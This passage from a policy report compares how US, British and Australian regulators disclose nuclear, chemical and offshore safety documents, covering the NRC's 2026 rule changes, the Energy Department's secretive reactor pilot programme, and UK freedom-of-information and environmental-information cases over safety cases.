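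The rule also ends the requirement that NRC staff compile a hearing file for the parties. Most of what went into that file should already be in the docket, so the change will hardly affect a law firm familiar with ADAMS, but it might affect a residents' group. The rule also generally exempts internal text and voice messages from the material that parties must disclose automatically. Some of these messages would presumably have been trivial, but an engineer may well first express doubts in a text message rather than a formal letter.

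When the NRC made its hearings less formal in 2004, the public-interest groups Citizens Awareness Network, a New England anti-nuclear group, and Public Citizen were among those that challenged the new rules in court. They argued that the rules took away the means of testing evidence, especially an automatic right to cross-examine witnesses. A federal appeals court upheld the rules, partly because judges could still allow cross-examination where the facts required it. The 2026 rule limits the parties further, since oral hearings are no longer the default.

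After receiving 33 separate comments on the 2026 proposal, the NRC dropped two of its more restrictive ideas. Petitioners would have had to set out more of their evidence at the start, and to argue about standing and their contentions in separate rounds. The NRC also added 10 to 20 days to several deadlines and continued to let people represent themselves. Gayed thinks the changes make it harder for opponents to argue in court that the NRC has shut them out. The changes are also fairly clear evidence that comments can alter a rule. The British figures don't provide evidence this clear that comments can alter a reactor design.

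Some designs may reach the NRC with much of their safety review already done elsewhere. In October 2026, the NRC completed another rule, which lets applicants rely on earlier Energy or War Department authorisations of demonstration reactors. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, reports that lawmakers and other organisations had raised concerns about the rule.

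### A narrower job for the advisory committee

In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule under which its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on important safety questions, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes Nieh as saying that this focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also supported the rule, which takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September timeline listed the planned rule under a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions".

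The committee's time is limited, and few people would want it to spend a meeting on a routine amendment. NuScale's first design would surely have counted as novel, so the committee could still have raised the boron problem under the new rule. The risk is greater with later applications. The committee's remaining concern in 2020 was what operators would do after an accident, and those procedures become definite only when someone applies to run a plant. By then the NRC may regard the design as familiar, and there may be no public letter on whether the procedures are good enough.

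## The US Energy Department's reactor pilot programme

The US Department of Energy is reviewing companies' reactor designs without keeping a public docket. The NRC licenses commercial reactors, but the department has always supervised its own, which it used mainly for research and nuclear weapons work. President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), extended this arrangement to private test reactors. The order aimed to bring at least three reactors to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

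In August 2025 the department chose ten companies with a total of 11 projects. The companies had to use their own money and sites but did not need an NRC licence, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025). The department relies on a law that covers reactors built under contract with it and "for the account of" the department. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, thinks this is legally dubious. He writes in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) that a company that wants to sell power commercially will still need an NRC licence.

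### Rules the department can change by itself

The department governs reactors through regulations and through directives called orders. It must publish a proposal and invite comments before it changes a regulation, but it can rewrite an order internally. The difference used to matter less because the department posted its orders in a public database.

Over the autumn and winter of 2025, the department rewrote more than a dozen orders for the new programme. It shared them with the ten companies but not with the public. The radio network NPR obtained copies and revealed the changes on 28 January 2026 in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*. The same month, the department proposed dropping some worker safety standards, on matters such as welding and respirators. It had to publish that proposal because the standards were regulations.

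The department told NPR that it had given the companies early copies as part of an "iterative effort", and that it expected to post the orders later in the year. NPR's copies had "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that in February the department put the orders on its Idaho office's website and told NPR so in reply to a freedom of information request. The department might have published them anyway, but the request and the news story probably made it do so sooner.

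Some information about the orders was already public. The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the standard that sets out the approval process, lists them by number and title. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, linked to the standard in a blog post on 1 December. The post explains the review steps in detail but does not mention that the orders had been shortened, presumably because the alliance had not seen them.

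### What outsiders found in the orders

NPR counted more than 750 pages of cuts, which left about a third of the original text. Nearly two-thirds of the cuts came from security, where a 23-page order replaced seven directives totalling more than 500 pages. Detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours disappeared. Lyman said the new text let companies "write their own ticket" on security, and he was especially worried about designs whose more highly enriched uranium might attract thieves. The department replied that it had removed only requirements unnecessary for security.

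The orders also dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal limit. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, said this could lower costs by allowing thinner concrete shielding and longer shifts. Not all outside experts objected. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, agreed that the principle was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, thought it had cost the industry money without causing great problems. The department's position was unclear because it acknowledged removing the principle from the orders but said that "the ALARA standards have not changed".

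A change to the rules on waste water was smaller but easier to judge. The old order prohibited discharges of radioactive material into sewers that the federal government does not own, with a few exceptions. Under the new one, companies should avoid discharges into sewers. Campbell pointed out that a company following only the new order might break the Clean Water Act, which still applies. The department said it follows the applicable federal environmental requirements.

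By comparing the two texts, these experts could show that a requirement had been removed or weakened, which nobody outside the programme could have done before the leak. The comparison did not establish that any reactor was less safe, because a company may still build thick shielding or choose to follow the NRC's rules, which the department's standard generally allows. Some of the 750 pages may also have done nothing for safety. NPR's follow-up report does not mention the department restoring any of them.

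Publication also let readers check what the department had said about its "Concierge Team", a group that helps companies through the approval process. The department told NPR in January that membership gave nobody authority over its safety reviewers. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Policy for Offsite Nuclear Facilities*, team members report directly to the Energy Secretary, whose representatives have the final say on "deconflicting barriers in the process". The team also decides, with a safety official's agreement, whether a company may depart from the standard. The need for that agreement is a safeguard, but few readers of the January statement would have guessed that the team had any part in such decisions.

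The same policy contains some evidence in the department's favour. It keeps the existing guideline of 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for protecting the public in an accident. It also adds a goal of 5 rem, the yearly legal limit for an American nuclear worker, at the site's public boundary. But the goal is an "aiming point", not a requirement, and the policy is ambiguous about which accidents it covers. It gives the cut-off frequency as "10E-6" a year, which probably means one in a million but literally means one in 100,000.

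Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC from 2021 until Trump fired him in 2025, objected mainly to the secrecy, which he thought was a poor way to build the public trust that nuclear power needs. Huff asked why the department could share the orders with companies but not with everyone else. Security might have justified withholding some of the rules on guards, but probably not the rules on sewers.

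### Safety analyses that outsiders can't read

The orders set only general rules, so an outsider would need the company's safety analysis and the department's evaluation of it to judge a particular reactor. Under the standard, a company first agrees with the department on which rules apply. It submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half finished, and a final one when the reactor is substantially complete. The department aims to approve or comment on each document within 45 days of accepting it. Its staff write a safety evaluation report, check that the company is ready to operate, and pass the decision on starting the reactor to the Secretary.

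The process therefore produces documents much like the NRC's, but the standard does not require the department to publish them or invite public comment on a reactor.

| What an outsider might want | NRC licensing | Pilot programme |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety analysis | In the docket, with confidential passages removed | Apparently none published |
| The reviewers' questions | Formal requests and replies in the docket | Comments go to the company, sometimes in draft so that it can settle them early |
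| The regulator's evaluation | In the docket | Apparently none published |
| Reasons for withholding | Usually a sworn statement from the owner | None, because there is no redacted version |
| A chance to object | Hearings, for those who qualify | No equivalent in the standard |

As of early December 2026, neither the department nor the companies appear to have released a safety analysis or evaluation for any pilot reactor, even in redacted form. Some of the contents must be commercially confidential or sensitive for security reasons, but outsiders cannot tell how much. They can request the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as NPR did for the orders.

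The public has seen only announcements of the department's approvals. The manager of its Idaho office reported on LinkedIn that it had approved a preliminary analysis from Aalo Atomics, a Texas company, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE approves safety analysis for Aalo Atomics*. Aalo's president announced the final approval in May. Arafat (2026), in *DOE-Idaho Approves Aalo's Documented Safety Analysis for the Aalo-X Critical Test Reactor*, calls the department's rigour comparable to the NRC's and recommends that regulators worldwide study its approach. Those regulators can read the standard but can't see how the department applied it to Aalo's reactor. In the invented pump case, they would have only the decision notice.

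The department has been more open about test reactors in the past. Its *Assessment of the DOE Readiness Assessment Process* (2017) examined how the Idaho office had checked that an old test reactor was ready to restart. Its *Conceptual Safety Design Report Assessment* (2020) covered an early safety document for a planned test reactor. Both gave outsiders a written judgement on the quality of the work, though neither was a full safety analysis.

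Supporters of the programme argue that experiments need a different kind of review. Isaiah Taylor, who founded the reactor company Valar Atomics, says the NRC "is not built for R&D", and the head of Antares Nuclear, another participant, notes that the department's laboratories have run experimental reactors for decades. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer, says the worst possible accident is smaller in a smaller reactor. Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* reports all three views. They are decent reasons for a shorter review but don't explain why its result should be private. If anything, a short analysis of a small reactor would be easier to redact and publish.

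Oklo's Aurora reactor offers the clearest comparison between the two regulators. The NRC denied Oklo's licence application in 2022 because of "significant information gaps" in its account of possible accidents and its classification of safety systems. Oklo could have resubmitted the application but did not. World Nuclear News' *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis for an Aurora plant in Idaho. Oklo says it kept working on its accident analysis throughout, so it may well have filled the gaps. Unlike the NRC's reasons for denying the application, the department's reasons for approving the analysis are not available to outsiders.

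Published reasons would be particularly useful because Chris Wright, the Energy Secretary, sat on Oklo's board until he took office in 2025. Under the department's policy, the Secretary approves the start-up of new reactors unless the department delegates the decision. There is no evidence that the connection affected the review, but the department could show more convincingly that it did not by releasing its evaluation.

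The department also exempted the reactors from environmental reviews, which would have produced another public document. Legal Planet's *New Trump Nuclear Reactor Policy* (2026), a post on an environmental law blog, criticises the department for giving no advance notice of the exemption and inviting comments only after adopting it. The post accepts that the changes may speed things up at first, but predicts that they will probably deepen distrust of the industry and that lawsuits will cause delays later.

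### The reactors since July 2026

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four reactors had reached criticality by the programme's deadline of 4 July. Three of them were at Idaho National Laboratory, although the executive order had described a programme outside the national laboratories. *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, a set of slides by Garrish, the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy, gives the dates and power levels.

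Three of the four reactors ran at almost no power, with Antares under 100 watts, Aalo under 10 and Deployable Energy under 1. The fourth, Valar's reactor in Utah, produced 100 kilowatts of heat on 2 July and generated enough electricity to run a small computer. The slides label this "full power", but another slide lists the design's output as about 250 kilowatts. The safety analysis would presumably show whether the department had set a lower limit for the test, and why.

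A reactor running at a few watts produces very little heat or radioactive waste, so a successful start is weak evidence about its safety at full power. Aalo plans to run a test at 30 megawatts in 2027, more than three million times the power of its July experiment. Lyman made a similar point in *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026) and called the race to the deadline "essentially an exercise in public relations". Touran, who is not part of the programme, was delighted that companies were at last building reactors and finding out whether anyone would buy them.

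More reactors have since moved forward. Oklo announced in August that a low-power test reactor in Texas had reached criticality. The department also approved the first safety agreement for Deep Fission, which wants to put reactors at the bottom of mile-deep boreholes (both reported in World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). In October the department approved the final safety analysis for a reactor at a Texas A&M University campus, leaving only the readiness review before a decision on start-up (World Nuclear News, *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis*, 2026). Antares has begun taking its first electricity-producing reactor through the department's review (Patel, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*, 2026).

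Even if outsiders had every document, the pace of approvals would limit what they could do with them. The department approved Deployable's preliminary analysis on 22 May and its final one on 11 June, and the reactor went critical on 30 June, 39 days after the first approval. That may be ample time to review an experiment of less than a watt, but the 45-day target also applies to the larger reactors. In NuScale's case, the advisory committee raised the boron problem more than three years into the NRC's review.

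### From test reactor to commercial licence

The department's unpublished evaluations may also shape later NRC decisions. In October 2025 the two agencies agreed that the NRC would create a faster route for designs the department had authorised and tested. Under the agreement, as quoted by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the NRC should concentrate on new risks "rather than revisiting risks that have already been addressed". The NRC has lent about a dozen staff to the department's reviews, and says it will build on sound work and not repeat it. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, thinks the agency must do its own analysis.

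A company relying on the department's review would presumably have to file at least part of it with the NRC, and the public might then be able to read a redacted version. By then the reactor could have been running for years. NRC staff on loan to the department who disagree with a conclusion must use the department's procedure for technical disputes, not the NRC's, though the alliance notes that the NRC may revisit the same concern when it licenses a later reactor.

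The department is extending the pilot's approach to new applicants through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The scheme's application requirements will mirror the pilot's, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE Nuclear Energy Launch Pad “extends and expands” pilot programs* (2026).

Valar's plans show how much could depend on the choice of regulator. The company wants to build 456 reactors in Utah, alongside data centres and a fuel factory, on more than 9,000 acres of federal land. According to nuclear-news' *Details emerge on Valar's Utah plans* (2026), a repost of a trade report, it is unknown whether Valar will seek the department's approval for the reactors, and doubtful that a project of this size could count as a test. Valar is also suing the NRC, arguing that the commission has no authority over small reactors. Taylor says the company will apply for an NRC licence "when we're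 ready".

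## Requests for safety cases under British and European information law

The Energy Department's orders probably became public sooner because NPR had asked for them. In Britain, regulators publish hardly any safety cases and leave many specialist assessments off their websites, so a request is often the only way to see these documents. Anyone can make a request without giving a reason, and the authority normally has 20 working days to answer. The requester can ask the authority to review its decision, and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent official who can read the withheld text and order its release. Either side can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, and then to the Upper Tribunal and the courts on points of law.

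The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers all kinds of recorded information. When someone requests environmental information, an authority must instead apply the Environmental Information Regulations 2004.

### Why it matters which law applies

In its *Decision Notice* (2008) on a dispute about nuclear material at Dounreay, in the north of Scotland, the Information Commissioner's Office found that a safety case is environmental information. The Commissioner reasoned that a safety case is a measure designed to protect air, water, soil and other parts of the environment, and the Environmental Information Regulations cover such measures.

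The two laws offer similar grounds for refusal, but an authority has to show different things.

| Ground | Under the Act, the authority must show that | Under the Regulations, the authority must show that |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interests | Disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, or would be likely to | The law protects the information's confidentiality for the sake of a legitimate economic interest, and disclosure would harm that confidentiality |
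| Confidence | An outsider supplied the information and could win a court case for breach of confidence | Disclosure would harm a supplier whom nobody could have compelled to provide the information, and who has not agreed to its release |
| National security | Withholding is necessary to safeguard national security | Disclosure would harm national security |
| Health and safety | Disclosure would endanger someone, or would be likely to | Disclosure would harm public safety |
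| A ban in another law | The ban covers the information | No such ground exists, because the Regulations override other bans |
| Excessive work | Answering would exceed a fixed limit, equivalent to 18 or 24 hours' work | The request is "manifestly unreasonable" |

Under the Regulations, the authority must also apply a public interest test to every ground in the table, starting from a presumption in favour of disclosure. It can refuse only if the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it. The Act has a similar test for commercial interests, national security and health and safety, but not for the other three grounds.

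If a neighbour asked ONR for the pump maker's table of test starts, ONR might refuse under the Act because the operator supplied the table in confidence. It could do so without separately weighing the neighbour's interest in the failures, although a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence claim could succeed. Under the Regulations, ONR could not rely on the operator's interests as a supplier if it could have compelled the operator to supply the table. ONR would have to show that disclosure would harm a legitimate economic interest, and then explain why that harm mattered more than letting people see how often the pumps fail.

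In an earlier case about the expansion of an airport near the Dungeness nuclear power station, *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2016), the Information Commissioner told ONR that it should have used the Regulations instead. ONR switched to them, but the requester still lost.

### The Aarhus Convention and the Hinkley Point company

The Environmental Information Regulations come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge them in court. The European Union put the right to information into Directive 2003/4, which Britain implemented through the Regulations. Britain remains a party to the Convention, and its judges still interpret the Regulations in line with the directive.

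The directive defines a public authority broadly enough to include some private companies. In March 2024 Fish Legal, which campaigns through the courts against damage to fisheries, asked the company building Hinkley Point C about the station's cooling water intake. The company replied that it was not a public authority. The Information Commissioner's Office ordered it to respond (ICO, 2024), and the company appealed twice.

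The company lost its second appeal in *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd v Information Commissioner and Fish Legal* (Upper Tribunal, 2026). The judge accepted that the state had entrusted the company with a service of public interest and given it special powers, such as compulsory purchase and making byelaws. The company objected that holders of about 140 similar planning consents and more than 550 electricity generation licences would pass the first part of this test. The judge replied that they would also need special powers to qualify, and accepted that a large number of bodies might do so.

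If the ruling stands, people can ask this duty holder directly for its safety case instead of asking ONR. The same grounds for refusal would apply, and the company would have more reason than ONR to use them.

### Do accident analyses count as information on emissions?

Under regulation 12(9), an authority can't use commercial confidentiality or a supplier's interests to withhold information on emissions. It can still rely on national security and public safety. Cornerstone Barristers' *Information Tribunal considers tensions between national security and climate change* describes a case in which the Commissioner accepted that MI5 could withhold data on its carbon emissions on security grounds, and the requester appealed.

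In November 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union gave two rulings in pesticide cases on what counts as information on emissions into the environment. In case C-673/13 P, campaigners wanted documents from the EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. In C-442/14, a Dutch bee charity wanted studies that manufacturers had given to the Dutch authorities. The court held that emissions include actual or foreseeable releases under normal or realistic conditions of use, not only releases from factories. It also held that the public is entitled to information that lets it check whether the authorities assessed those releases correctly.

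But the court excluded hypothetical emissions. In the glyphosate case, it also rejected a lower court's view that information qualifies if it has a sufficiently direct link to emissions. Almost everything in a pesticide file has some link to emissions, so that test would have left little protection for commercial secrets.

A reactor's routine discharges clearly qualify. Its accident analyses are harder to classify, because neither ruling concerned accidents. A requester could argue that the company must have foreseen a release to analyse it, and that the court wanted people to be able to check such assessments. A regulator could answer that a release expected once in 100,000 years is hypothetical. The regulator probably has the better argument, because a severe accident is hardly a normal condition of use. Small leaks that happen every few years would be harder to exclude. Even a requester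 who won might be refused the analyses, because authorities usually withhold them on security grounds.

### Seven files from Dounreay

On 1 March 2006, someone asked the UK Atomic Energy Authority for 11 files about Dounreay. The Authority released four within a month. The other seven were safety cases, safety reviews and supporting papers for buildings that stored fissile and other special nuclear material, and the Authority refused to release any of them. It feared that someone might steal the material for a "dirty bomb", disperse it on the site or hold it for ransom. The requester asked the Authority to check whether everything in the files was really secret, and three days later it replied that everything was.

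The Commissioner began enquiries in June 2007, 14 months after receiving the complaint. In January 2008, after several rounds of questions, the Authority found that some of the information was not exempt and released it. The Commissioner let it withhold the rest, which described the buildings' layout, where the material was, how many staff were present and what would happen if protective systems failed. The Commissioner accepted that the potential harm from disclosure outweighed the benefit to public understanding. The Authority had considered editing the files but said that what remained would be "limited and meaningless".

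This was surely the right result for the most sensitive details, but the reasoning is a less convincing guide to other safety cases. It relied partly on 2005 government guidance that called for case-by-case judgements but listed safety cases as "not releasable". The notice also wrongly describes an uncontrolled chain reaction in such a store as a nuclear explosion. A criticality accident can kill people nearby with radiation, but it does not explode like a bomb. The mistake probably didn't affect the result, because theft was a serious enough danger, but it suggests that the Commissioner was poorly placed to question the Authority's technical judgement.

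The guidance also suggested giving sensitive information only to people able to keep it secure. The Authority pointed out that this was impossible, since disclosure under the Act is disclosure to everyone. British information law has no equivalent of the protective orders that let some objectors read confidential reactor documents in the United States.

### What people can learn about chemical sites

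The EU's Seveso III Directive covers sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Britain implemented it through the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015. COMAH regulations apply mainly to the chemical industry but also to some nuclear sites, as the European Court of Human Rights notes in *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom*.

Every site covered must make public what it does, the hazards of its main substances in simple terms, and how people nearby will be warned of an accident. "Upper tier" sites, which hold the largest amounts of hazardous substances, must add a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them. They also send the regulators a safety report, much like a safety case. Under the directive, people can ask to see this report. If the authorities withhold parts of it, such as for security reasons, they must provide an amended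 version, which could be a non-technical summary.

### The fuel depot at Redcliffe Bay

The depot at Redcliffe Bay, beside the Severn Estuary, stores aviation fuel for the armed forces and for airports including Heathrow. Its 2014 safety report showed that the depot was not safe enough in at least three important accident scenarios. Rodney Wheeler asked the Ministry of Defence for the report in March 2014.

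The Ministry first refused because the report was unfinished. It then took 21 months to review that refusal, although the limit was 40 working days. In January 2016 it sent Wheeler a copy with technical information about equipment, emergency procedures and staffing redacted. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2016) records his complaint that much of this was already public. The Ministry had cut the tank capacities, which were in the released 2008 report, and the pipe dimensions, which were in the 2003 one. The Commissioner criticised the delay but upheld the redactions, accepting that an authority may withhold security information that it has previously released.

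The Ministry later gave Wheeler a "lightly redacted" copy, so it must have decided that much of what the Commissioner had allowed it to withhold was safe to disclose.

In August 2015, while still waiting for the report, Wheeler asked the Environment Agency what improvements the regulators had agreed with the depot's owner. The agency found two relevant documents, released a small part of one, and withheld the rest on grounds of security and commercial confidentiality. ICO (2016) rejected the commercial claim because the agency had not given enough evidence for it, and ordered the agency to release the material it covered. Wheeler appealed against the rest of the decision. The First-tier Tribunal's *Rodney Wheeler v Information Commissioner* (2017), which the panel did not finish until May 2018, explains in unusual detail how judges weigh a site's safety against its security.

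The agency had to show that harm was more probable than not. The tribunal treated an increased risk of attack as a harm in itself, so the agency only had to show that disclosure would probably make an attack more likely. The tribunal also accepted the "mosaic effect", in which someone combines harmless-looking facts into something dangerous. Wheeler had worked out from planning records which tanks were in use, and the tribunal said that the withheld documents would confirm or correct such guesses. This is a good reason to withhold information about the current state of the tanks, but a weaker reason to withhold pipe dimensions that have been public for years.

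An expert from the agency told the tribunal that the authorities had been giving the public less detail since the 2015 rules took effect. For example, people could learn that a substance was flammable or toxic but not much more. Attacks on two French industrial sites in 2015 had made the authorities more cautious.

During the appeal, the agency released more of its cost-benefit report but gave some risks only as powers of ten. A reader might see, for example, that the chance of an accident had fallen from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ a year. The agency defined 10⁻⁴ as anything from one in 10,000 to almost one in 1,000. If 10⁻³ works the same way, the improvements could have cut the risk almost a hundredfold or hardly at all. The agency said these ranges were enough to show whether a risk was tolerable, but they are much less useful for judging whether the money was well spent.

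Wheeler wanted the exact figures to check the regulators' work. The tribunal replied that "the public are not the auditors" and that the agency's access to the full figures reduced the need for outside scrutiny. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about the company, but much less so to concerns about the regulator. The agency had conceded that openness would encourage regulators to assess sites thoroughly.

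Wheeler also received less information because of how he worded his request. He had asked for the "agreed" improvements, so the tribunal held that the rejected ones were outside the request. He therefore could not see whether the regulators had turned down a safer option because it was too expensive.

### Reports by regulators

The First-tier Tribunal was even more protective of a regulator's own reports in a case about Britain's nuclear weapons programme. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, reports annually on the programme's safety. The Ministry routinely released these reports from 2005 to 2015 and then stopped, according to The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*. The researcher Peter Burt requested the 2015–16 report under the Freedom of Information Act.

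In *Ministry of Defence; Peter Burt v Information Commissioner* (2021), the tribunal let the Ministry withhold information about the UK's nuclear capability. 5 Essex Chambers' *Witholding information concerning the UK's nuclear capability* reports that the judge compared the Ministry to any business that gives a regulator confidential information, and said that regulators have some duty to keep what they inspect confidential. The judge also reasoned that Russia's more aggressive behaviour justified more caution than in earlier years.

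Shortly before the hearing, the Ministry released four pages of the report, which showed that the regulator had too few qualified staff to complete all its "essential tasks". This matters a great deal to anyone relying on the regulator, though it might also be of slight interest to a hostile state. The four pages suggest that the Ministry could have released more of the report without describing any weapons.

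A Scottish ruling in 2025, by contrast, favoured disclosure. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) had withheld files about radioactive problems at Faslane and Coulport, the naval bases for Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. Scotland has its own information laws and commissioner, David Hamilton, who ordered SEPA to release most of the material. Much of it concerned poor maintenance and routine inspections, and Hamilton doubted that releasing it would threaten "anything other than reputations". SEPA could still withhold building names, exact locations and some working practices. The news outlet The Ferret had requested the files, and its article *Faslane radioactive secrets revealed* reports that the Ministry of Defence had blocked SEPA from releasing the information.

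Security claims have also failed in England. Solicitors Journal's *First-tier Tribunal allows environmental information appeal against Affinity Water's national security claims* reports that a requester won a case about the locations of boreholes after the Commissioner had sided with the water company. Commercial claims, however, sometimes succeed. In *Alan Smith v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the tribunal let a fire authority withhold technical information about a fire at a Liverpool battery site. Solicitors Journal's *Smith v The Information Commissioner* reports that commercial confidentiality outweighed the public's interest in safety.

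### An ordinary request to ONR

Most requests never reach a tribunal. In late 2025 someone, apparently from the campaign group TASC, asked ONR about coastal erosion at Sizewell C and requested the latest site data report, which describes hazards such as flooding and earthquakes. ONR said in December that it needed more time to weigh the public interest. On 21 January 2026 it released the report with redactions and published its reply, *Erosion at the North end of the Sizewell C site* (2026).

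ONR explained its redactions more fully in this reply than in the reports it publishes on its own initiative. For security reasons, it removed information about emergency arrangements, the locations of important buildings and the risk of turbine fragments hitting Sizewell B. But ONR had already published a good deal about the turbine hazard in its June 2024 reassessment. The site report may contain more detail, but ONR did not mention in its reply what it had already published.

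The commercial redactions are harder to defend. ONR withheld how often the reactor might shut down automatically, and figures for extreme sea and air temperatures, because these could affect the station's output and its business case. It also withheld some earthquake data as confidential, partly because the data were out of date and would mislead readers. ONR could have released the data with a note that they were out of date.

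ONR handled the request under the Freedom of Information Act, although coastal erosion and sea temperature are plainly environmental information. Under the Environmental Information Regulations, it would have had to weigh the public interest before withholding the earthquake data, and to show that releasing the temperatures would harm the companies, not just that it would be likely to. ONR might still have reached the same decision.

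ONR (2025) used the Act again when someone asked for the safety case for Torness, a Scottish power station with cracks in the graphite bricks of its reactor cores. It sent its own assessment instead and withheld the numbers of cracks because they were export-controlled. When asked how many cracks the latest inspections had found, it gave no number and replied that "this number of cracked fuel bricks does not challenge safety margins".

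ONR sometimes releases almost nothing new. In *Security documentation on the GE Vernova Hitachi* (2026), it gave a requester links to assessment reports on the BWRX-300 reactor's security but withheld the other nine documents it had found.

### Asking for documents and publishing them

| Request | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell C site data report | About two months | A redacted report |
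| Dounreay safety files | 25 months, to the Commissioner's decision | Four files, and parts of the rest |
| Redcliffe Bay safety report | 29 months, to the Commissioner's decision | A redacted report, and later a fuller one |
| Redcliffe Bay improvements | 33 months, to the tribunal's decision | Parts of two documents |
| Hinkley Point C cooling water intake | 27 months, to the Upper Tribunal's decision | A ruling that the company is covered by the Regulations |

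An undisputed request can be faster than proactive publication. ONR, for example, took ten months to publish its report on the Sizewell C company's fitness to hold a licence. If a request is disputed, the requester may wait years, and the company may have finished the work in question by then.

The timing of a request also matters, because the Court of Appeal ruled in July 2026 that the Regulations cover only what an authority holds on the day the request arrives. Local Government Lawyer reports that the case began in April 2020 with a request to the Health and Safety Executive about its inspection of a demolition site. Someone who asks for an ONR assessment the week before an inspector finishes it would have to ask again. If ONR routinely published its assessments, requesters would not have to time their requests.

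Requests cost the public little but can be expensive for authorities. Wheeler's appeal over the Redcliffe Bay improvements produced 799 pages of open evidence and two witness statements from agency staff. Authorities may also refuse broad requests because of the work involved. The ICO's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2014) upheld ONR's refusal to provide details of ten years of nuclear incidents. ONR gave the same reason in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026) for withholding senior managers' discussions of the government's plans to overhaul nuclear regulation. Redacting each report when it is written would avoid such backlogs, but staff would spend time redacting many reports that nobody reads.

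Requests are most useful to people who already know a site well. Wheeler could challenge the redactions because he had the 2003 and 2008 reports to compare them with. The Environment Agency argued that the information he had received was not widely available, because he had not passed it on. The tribunal held that it was nevertheless in the public domain, but his neighbours would have had to ask him for it or make their own requests. ONR partly avoids this problem by posting its replies online.

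One advantage of requests over proactive publication is that someone independent can check the redactions. Nobody outside ONR has to approve the redactions it makes to reports on its website, but a reader who requests a missing passage can complain to the Commissioner if ONR refuses. At Dounreay, the Commissioner's questions were enough to make the Authority release information it had twice said was secret.

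## Offshore oil and gas in Australia and Britain: public environment plans, private safety cases

Australia's offshore regulator publishes more of what companies write than British regulators publish of nuclear safety cases, but only for environment plans. The National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) regulates oil and gas work in Australian federal waters. Before anyone drills a well there, NOPSEMA must accept an environment plan, which covers harm to the sea and coast, and a safety case, which covers danger to the people on the rig. Anyone can download the environment plan, but NOPSEMA doesn't publish the safety case, so anyone who wants to read it has to request it under freedom of information law.

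The environment plan and the safety case both cover blowouts, in which oil and gas escape from a well that nobody can shut. The gas may explode and kill the crew, and the oil may drift for hundreds of kilometres. A reader of the environment plan can learn how far the oil might reach, but probably not whether the crew could get off the rig.

| Document | What it covers | Who submits it | What the public gets |
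|---|---|---|---|
| Environment plan | Effects on wildlife, fishing and coasts, including oil spills | The company that holds the exploration or production rights | The plan, on submission and again on acceptance |
| Safety case | Fires, explosions and other dangers to people on the rig or platform | The operator of the rig or platform | Extracts, if someone requests them |
| Well operations management plan | The well's design, the pressures expected and how the company will keep control | The company that holds the rights | Nothing unless someone requests it |

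Environment regulations require NOPSEMA to publish environment plans. The safety regulations contain no such duty for safety cases, so NOPSEMA's general assessment policy applies. *Independent Audit of NOPSEMA's Consideration of Exploration in the Great Australian Bight* (Finkel, 2019) lists the policy's principles, one of which is to keep submitted documents confidential unless the law requires disclosure. Safety cases are therefore private largely because no rule requires NOPSEMA to publish them.

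### How environment plans became public

Until 2019 environment plans were private too. According to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science's *Draft amendments to the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Environment) Regulations*, NOPSEMA published outline details when it received a plan, and published a summary written by the company if it accepted the plan. If NOPSEMA never accepted a plan, the public might see almost none of it.

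BP wanted to drill in the Great Australian Bight, a vast bay on Australia's south coast with whales, sea lions and the country's most valuable stocks of southern bluefin tuna. It gave up in October 2016, before NOPSEMA had accepted an environment plan, so it never had to publish even a summary.

The government had begun reviewing the rules that March. Companies already had to consult "relevant persons", meaning government agencies and people whose functions, interests or activities the work might affect. No one else had a formal way to comment on exploration. Environmental and community groups wanted to see the plans before NOPSEMA decided, partly to check how companies had described and responded to the groups' objections. In November 2017 the resources minister, Matthew Canavan, announced that NOPSEMA would publish environment plans in full.

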